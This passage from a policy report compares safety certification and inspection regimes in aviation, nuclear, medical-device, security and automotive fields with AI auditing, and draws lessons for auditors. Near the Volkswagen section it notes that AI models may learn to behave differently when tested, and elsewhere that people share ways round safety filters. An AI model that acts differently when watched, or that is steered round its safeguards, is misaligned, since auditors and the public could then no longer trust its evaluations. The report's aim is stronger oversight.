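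| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | An independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An independent organisation |

The rule on assessors, reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, sometimes allows a choice between two levels of independence. It favours the more independent assessor when the technology is new, the design is complex or experience with similar systems is lacking. By that reasoning, an advanced AI system would usually need an outside organisation to assess it.

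An "independent organisation" can still belong to the same company as the development team. According to IEC guidance quoted by Omron, an internal body qualifies if its management and resources are separate from the team's. Ghanem and Al-Bander would probably give such a body P1, the grade for a second team in the same organisation. ABB adds that IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, is less strict and does not vary the required independence with the consequences of a failure.

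In the assessments that Lundteigen (2026) describes in *Functional Safety*, one or two people prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site, interviewing staff and spot-checking the main documents. One assessment is compulsory before the system starts up, and others follow at regular intervals, for example every five years.

Owners also have to update their reliability estimates with failures from actual use. For a simple device, the average chance of failing when needed is roughly the rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests. Suppose a valve fails unnoticed once in a million hours and staff test it every year (8,760 hours). The chance is about 0.44%, which meets SIL 2. If the valve turns out to fail three times as often, the chance rises to 1.3%, which is too high for SIL 2. Testing every six months brings it down to 0.66%. Lundteigen notes that more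 frequent tests compensate for an unreliable device without making it more reliable.

### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two of its own inspectors at each operating plant site. Its rules require the operator to give inspectors a free office and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation precautions. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The commission pays the inspectors and recovers most of its budget through fees, so a plant pays for inspection but cannot choose a lenient inspector.

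Nuclear inspectors have the kind of employee-like access that Sam Altman promised to AI evaluators, but a nuclear operator has no right to withdraw it. An AI inspector with the same rights could look at the safety filter's settings on any working day and ask the engineer on duty about them.

Having inspectors on site is not enough to verify an operator's claims. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid was corroding a hole in the reactor's lid. When workers discovered the hole in March 2002, less than a centimetre of steel lining remained. The operator later admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the commission about inspections of the lid, and paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. Although its inspectors had access to the plant, the commission had relied on the operator's account of a part that few people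 could see.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its method resembles a financial audit:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109 kg, they have to find out whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone might be able to make a bomb from.

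Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. The agency photographs the unique marks inside its traditional metal seals before use, then compares them when the seals come back. Its cameras protect their images against alteration. These records are checkable in the sense used here because the agency makes and controls them, even though the site belongs to the state under inspection.

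The accounts become less useful as plants get bigger. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors must then rely more on seals, cameras and other controls.

Inspectors can confirm that a state's declared nuclear material is accounted for and still miss material it has not declared. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iraq's declared stocks in order while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly on the same site. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. The agreement applies only to states that accept it, and a state can still obstruct inspections. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras that it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA knew the cameras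 were gone but had no recordings of what happened afterwards.

### Medical devices

EU law sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. Makers of most Class I devices, such as wheelchairs, declare that their own devices meet the rules. If a Class I device is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument, a notified body checks those aspects. Class IIa devices such as hearing aids, Class IIb devices such as ventilators and Class III devices such as pacemakers all require a notified body, which examines Class III devices most deeply. The EU AI Act's two routes follow a similar pattern.

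Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software can fall into any class. A program that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, and it is Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The same AI model could therefore need no outside check in a fitness app but the strictest one in a program that recommends cancer treatment.

### Security products

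Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and passport chips, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether the product's security functions work as described. Higher levels require them to examine more of the design and development, and EAL7 requires mathematical proof about the design.

A higher level means a deeper evaluation but not necessarily a safer product. The maker first writes a "security target" that describes the threats, the protections and the conditions of use. An EAL4 certificate for a product with an undemanding target may be worth less to a buyer than an EAL2 certificate for one that has to resist determined attackers.

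Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, against a profile that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed" community of users. By August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading between unpatched Windows 2000 machines. The certificate had never covered attacks by hostile strangers on the internet, so the worm did not prove it false. The US certification scheme has since moved away from assurance levels such as EAL4 towards detailed requirements for each type of product, which leaves makers less freedom to choose easy targets. AI Assurance Levels could also be misread as covering threats that the assessment excluded.

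### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Rushby notes that aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. But Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail, and FAA engineers did not fully reassess the stronger version.

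MCAS needed a new, independent hazard assessment after that change but did not get one. Comparing the code further with its requirements would have achieved little, because MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it to.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on its behalf. Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, according to figures that Brundage and colleagues cite. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Before the crashes, Rushby had presented the case for such delegation, which is that insiders know the system better and help a regulator cover more ground. Both points are still true, but these advantages are of little use if managers can overrule the insiders.

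In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. The evidence that oversight improved is mixed. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. This was a manufacturing fault, and the 2020 reforms mainly addressed design certification. That October, the US transportation department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for overseeing Boeing's production were not effective.

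### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP paid to assess its quality system, kept certifying the company until French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

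According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. A simple comparison of PIP's purchase records with its sales might have exposed the fraud by showing that it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The court held that the law at the time did not give notified bodies a general duty to make such checks, but did require them to act on signs that a device broke the rules.

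For an AI safety filter, the equivalent of PIP's purchase records would be a separate count of all customer requests.

From 2013 the EU pressed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and the 2017 regulation requires at least one every five years, with tests of sample products. It also subjects the notified bodies to closer supervision. The clearest effect so far has been a shortage of notified bodies ready to handle the extra work, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. It is harder to tell whether the reforms have prevented another fraud, because an undetected fraud would not appear in the figures.

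### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the software used clues such as steering, speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars fully applied their pollution controls during a test, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

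The official emissions test measured Volkswagen's cars accurately, but under conditions their software could recognise. It did not include measurements in ordinary driving. Researchers from West Virginia University took these with portable equipment, and their results prompted the regulators' investigation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015 and agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of far larger sums to compensate owners and repair or buy back cars.

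Since 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Diesel cars approved under the new system emit much less nitrogen oxide than earlier models, according to roadside measurements. This is the best evidence of success among the three reforms because it is a measure of the harm itself. The EU also gave the European Commission power to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

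AI models that can detect tests create the same problem for auditors. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software, so investigators could look for the code and the people who ordered it, but an AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending or knowing it.

### How AI compares

The AI row describes the usual position of the leading companies in December 2026.

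| Field | Unit examined | How often it changes | Agreed measure of failure | Inspector's legal access | Who appoints and pays | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software (US) | Software within one aircraft type | Seldom | Failures per flight hour | FAA can demand supporting data | FAA oversees; maker employs delegated staff | Grounding; fines |
| Industrial control | One safety function | Occasionally | Chance of failing when needed | Depends on national law and contract | Usually maker or plant owner | Loss of certificate; shutdown |
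| Nuclear plants (US) | Plant and operator | Seldom | Core damage per reactor-year | Immediate, unannounced | Regulator, mostly from operators' fees | Shutdown; fines; prosecution |
| Nuclear material | A state's nuclear material | Continually | Significant quantities | Set by treaty | IAEA, funded by member states | Referral to UN Security Council |
| Medical devices (EU) | Device and quality system | Every few years, software more often | No single rate; benefits must outweigh risks | Notified body can visit unannounced | Maker chooses and pays | Withdrawal from sale; prosecution |
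| Common Criteria | One version in a set configuration | Often, through patches | None | By contract | Maker pays an approved laboratory | Loss of certificate and sales |
| Leading AI companies | Usually a model, sometimes the company | Days or weeks | None | Mostly by contract | Company invites; some reviewers take no fee | Bad publicity; fines under some laws |

Among the schemes in the table, AI auditing most resembles Common Criteria, which is one of the weakest. Both deal with software that changes often, and neither has an agreed measure of failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that the audited company also pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. They reserve their top grade for auditors with enforceable rights of access, which nuclear inspectors have and AI auditors mostly lack.

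### The case for copying these regimes

Regulators inspect aircraft makers and nuclear operators even though both have valuable or dangerous secrets. Inspectors must usually keep what they learn confidential, which protects the secrets without letting the company decide what the inspectors see. AI companies object that outside inspection could expose trade secrets and slow their work, and similar confidentiality rules could address the first concern.

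The shortage of qualified AI auditors is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Brundage and colleagues point out that large, competent laboratories for testing consumer products developed once there was enough demand, though full participation often required a legal mandate. If lawmakers wait for enough auditors before requiring audits, there may never be enough demand to train them.

Safety checks can benefit the industry as well. Few people would fly if they thought it was dangerous, so airlines and manufacturers have a commercial interest in strict rules. AI companies that want hospitals and banks to rely on their models have a similar interest, although a company competing for market share may still put speed first.

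Aviation authorities approve critical software even though nobody can measure whether it fails only once in a billion hours. They accept indirect evidence and learn from every accident. AI regulators could likewise require good evidence about particular safeguards before anyone agrees on a failure rate for a whole model.

### Where the comparison misleads

Aviation's indirect evidence works partly because aircraft change slowly and are similar to one another. Rushby notes that new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, which gives committees time to update their standards. DO-178 first appeared in 1982, and its third revision came into use in 2012. An AI standard updated that slowly would be obsolete long before its first revision.

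Engineers can trace the written requirements for aircraft software to particular lines of code. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that this tracing fails for machine-learning models because they acquire their behaviour from data. Lundteigen writes that, for similar reasons, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. Work has begun on a standard that would allow it.

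Researchers have made some progress with small models. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argued that such a system could meet Level D objectives despite "major incompatibilities" with ordinary software. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an attempt to reach Level C with a model that reads runway signs. The researchers left out objectives that machine learning hardly affects and analysed the other 23. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model in place of the final code, and justified the last five through the design of the surrounding system, which limits the harm from a wrong answer. But reading runway signs is a narrow task, and nobody can write a comparable list of requirements for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

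A failure rate for such a chatbot would also need a unit, such as failures per request. A service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day at a rate of one failure per billion requests, even though that rate sounds as strict as the rule for aircraft. Companies and regulators would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, since some failures might be rude answers and others might help someone build a weapon.

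Attackers make the numbers even less reliable. Someone who finds a way round a safety filter can use it repeatedly and share it with thousands of others, whereas studying a valve's test results does not make the valve more likely to fail. According to the IEC's guide, IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a system. A filter that missed one in 1,000 test requests would fall within the SIL 2 range, but could miss every request from someone who knew a way round it.

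Brundage and colleagues warn against treating these industries as gold standards. Regulators often cannot match private salaries, and an agency that lacks expertise may accept what the company tells it. The danger is greater in AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models.

### What AI auditors can borrow

Inspectors' legal powers transfer to AI better than numerical targets do, because a right to enter and ask questions stays useful even when the product changes often. AI regulators could station inspectors at the leading companies, pay them through a levy and forbid company staff to announce the inspectors' visits. Inspectors would need to rotate, as they do at US nuclear plants, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Smaller companies would need a cheaper arrangement, such as occasional unannounced visits.

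Nuclear material accounting applies only partly to AI. The accounts of computing power that AAL-3 calls for resemble the IAEA's accounts of plutonium. But computing has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity". The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may also fall as methods improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is far more stable. Computing leaves no material to measure afterwards, so auditors need meter readings or logs recorded during the training run.

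Aviation's treatment of changes is a good model for AI, though a type certificate that stays valid for years would not be. Before relaxing a filter's threshold, a company could have to record which earlier test results the change might affect and repeat those tests. The US medical regulator, the FDA, offers a way to avoid a full review of every change. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a company can get advance approval for a plan that specifies how it will modify an AI-enabled device and test each modification. Like the EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes, this approach suits small updates better than new models.

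The older methods apply almost directly to one part of the example claim. Whether a filter recognises dangerous requests depends on a learned model, but the switch that turns the filter on and the program that sends requests through it are usually ordinary software. An auditor could demand written requirements for that software, trace them to the code and test what happens when a server fails. The system could also be designed to stop answering if the filter stopped, as the machine stops its blade when someone lifts the cover.

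AI regulators should also decide how much freedom to give companies in arguing that a system is safe. Rushby contrasts fixed standards, which preserve experience but adapt slowly, with safety cases, which a company can tailor to its own system. A tailored argument suits AI better, but it can lack substance. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Regulators could combine the two approaches by making a few checks compulsory, such as reconciling the filter's log with all requests, and requiring a safety case for the rest.

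Regulators should record the reason for each check they borrow. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C often gives no reason for its objectives, and that the experts who wrote it agreed on most of them without agreeing why they were needed. Rushby describes a demanding test at Level A whose only apparent purpose is thorough testing of the code. It also forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that should never run. A company could replace it with a newer method that tests the code just as thoroughly and lose the other two benefits without noticing. AI testing methods change much faster than those for aircraft, so auditors will face this problem more often.
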